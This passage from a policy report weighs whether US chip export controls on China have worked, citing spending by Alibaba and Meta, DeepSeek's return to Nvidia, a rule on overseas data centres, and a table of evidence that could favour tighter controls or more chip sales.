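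American companies also have far more money to spend than Chinese ones, so a large gap in computing power would not prove that the controls had worked. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone. The United States would probably have had a large lead in computing power even without the controls, although Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought better chips.

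Individual projects can provide clearer evidence. DeepSeek's failure to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, followed by its return to Nvidia, suggests that losing access to Nvidia would have delayed that model. Researchers could learn more by comparing Chinese developers that relied heavily on overseas data centres before the November 2026 rule with those that used chips inside China. If the first group fell behind after losing access, the rule would be a likely cause. The researchers would have to allow for differences between the companies, since the richest were the most able to rent chips abroad.

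### Evidence that could favour each side

Several developments over the next few years would make one American position more convincing than the other.

| Issue | Would favour tighter controls | Would favour more sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | They fall more than 14 months behind after losing overseas chips, and affected developers fall furthest | They stay about seven months behind despite losing those chips |
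| Chinese chip production | Shortages of memory and machines keep output low | Output grows faster after each new restriction and slower when imports resume |
| Value of a lead | AI systems that improve their successors turn a few months' lead into a growing one | Rivals keep reproducing each advance within months |
| Dependence | Chinese developers move to domestic chips even when they can buy American ones | Chinese developers delay that move, and Washington can win concessions by threatening to stop supplies |
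| American companies | Other customers buy the chips that China would have bought | Lost Chinese sales lead to cuts in research |

Chinese models could provide some of the earliest evidence, because the grace period for overseas data centres ends on 17 February 2027. But developers take months to train and release a model, so any effect on the best Chinese models may not appear until the second half of 2027. If Washington weakens the rule in trade talks before then, or enforces it poorly, a steady seven-month lag would be weak evidence of what strict controls can do.
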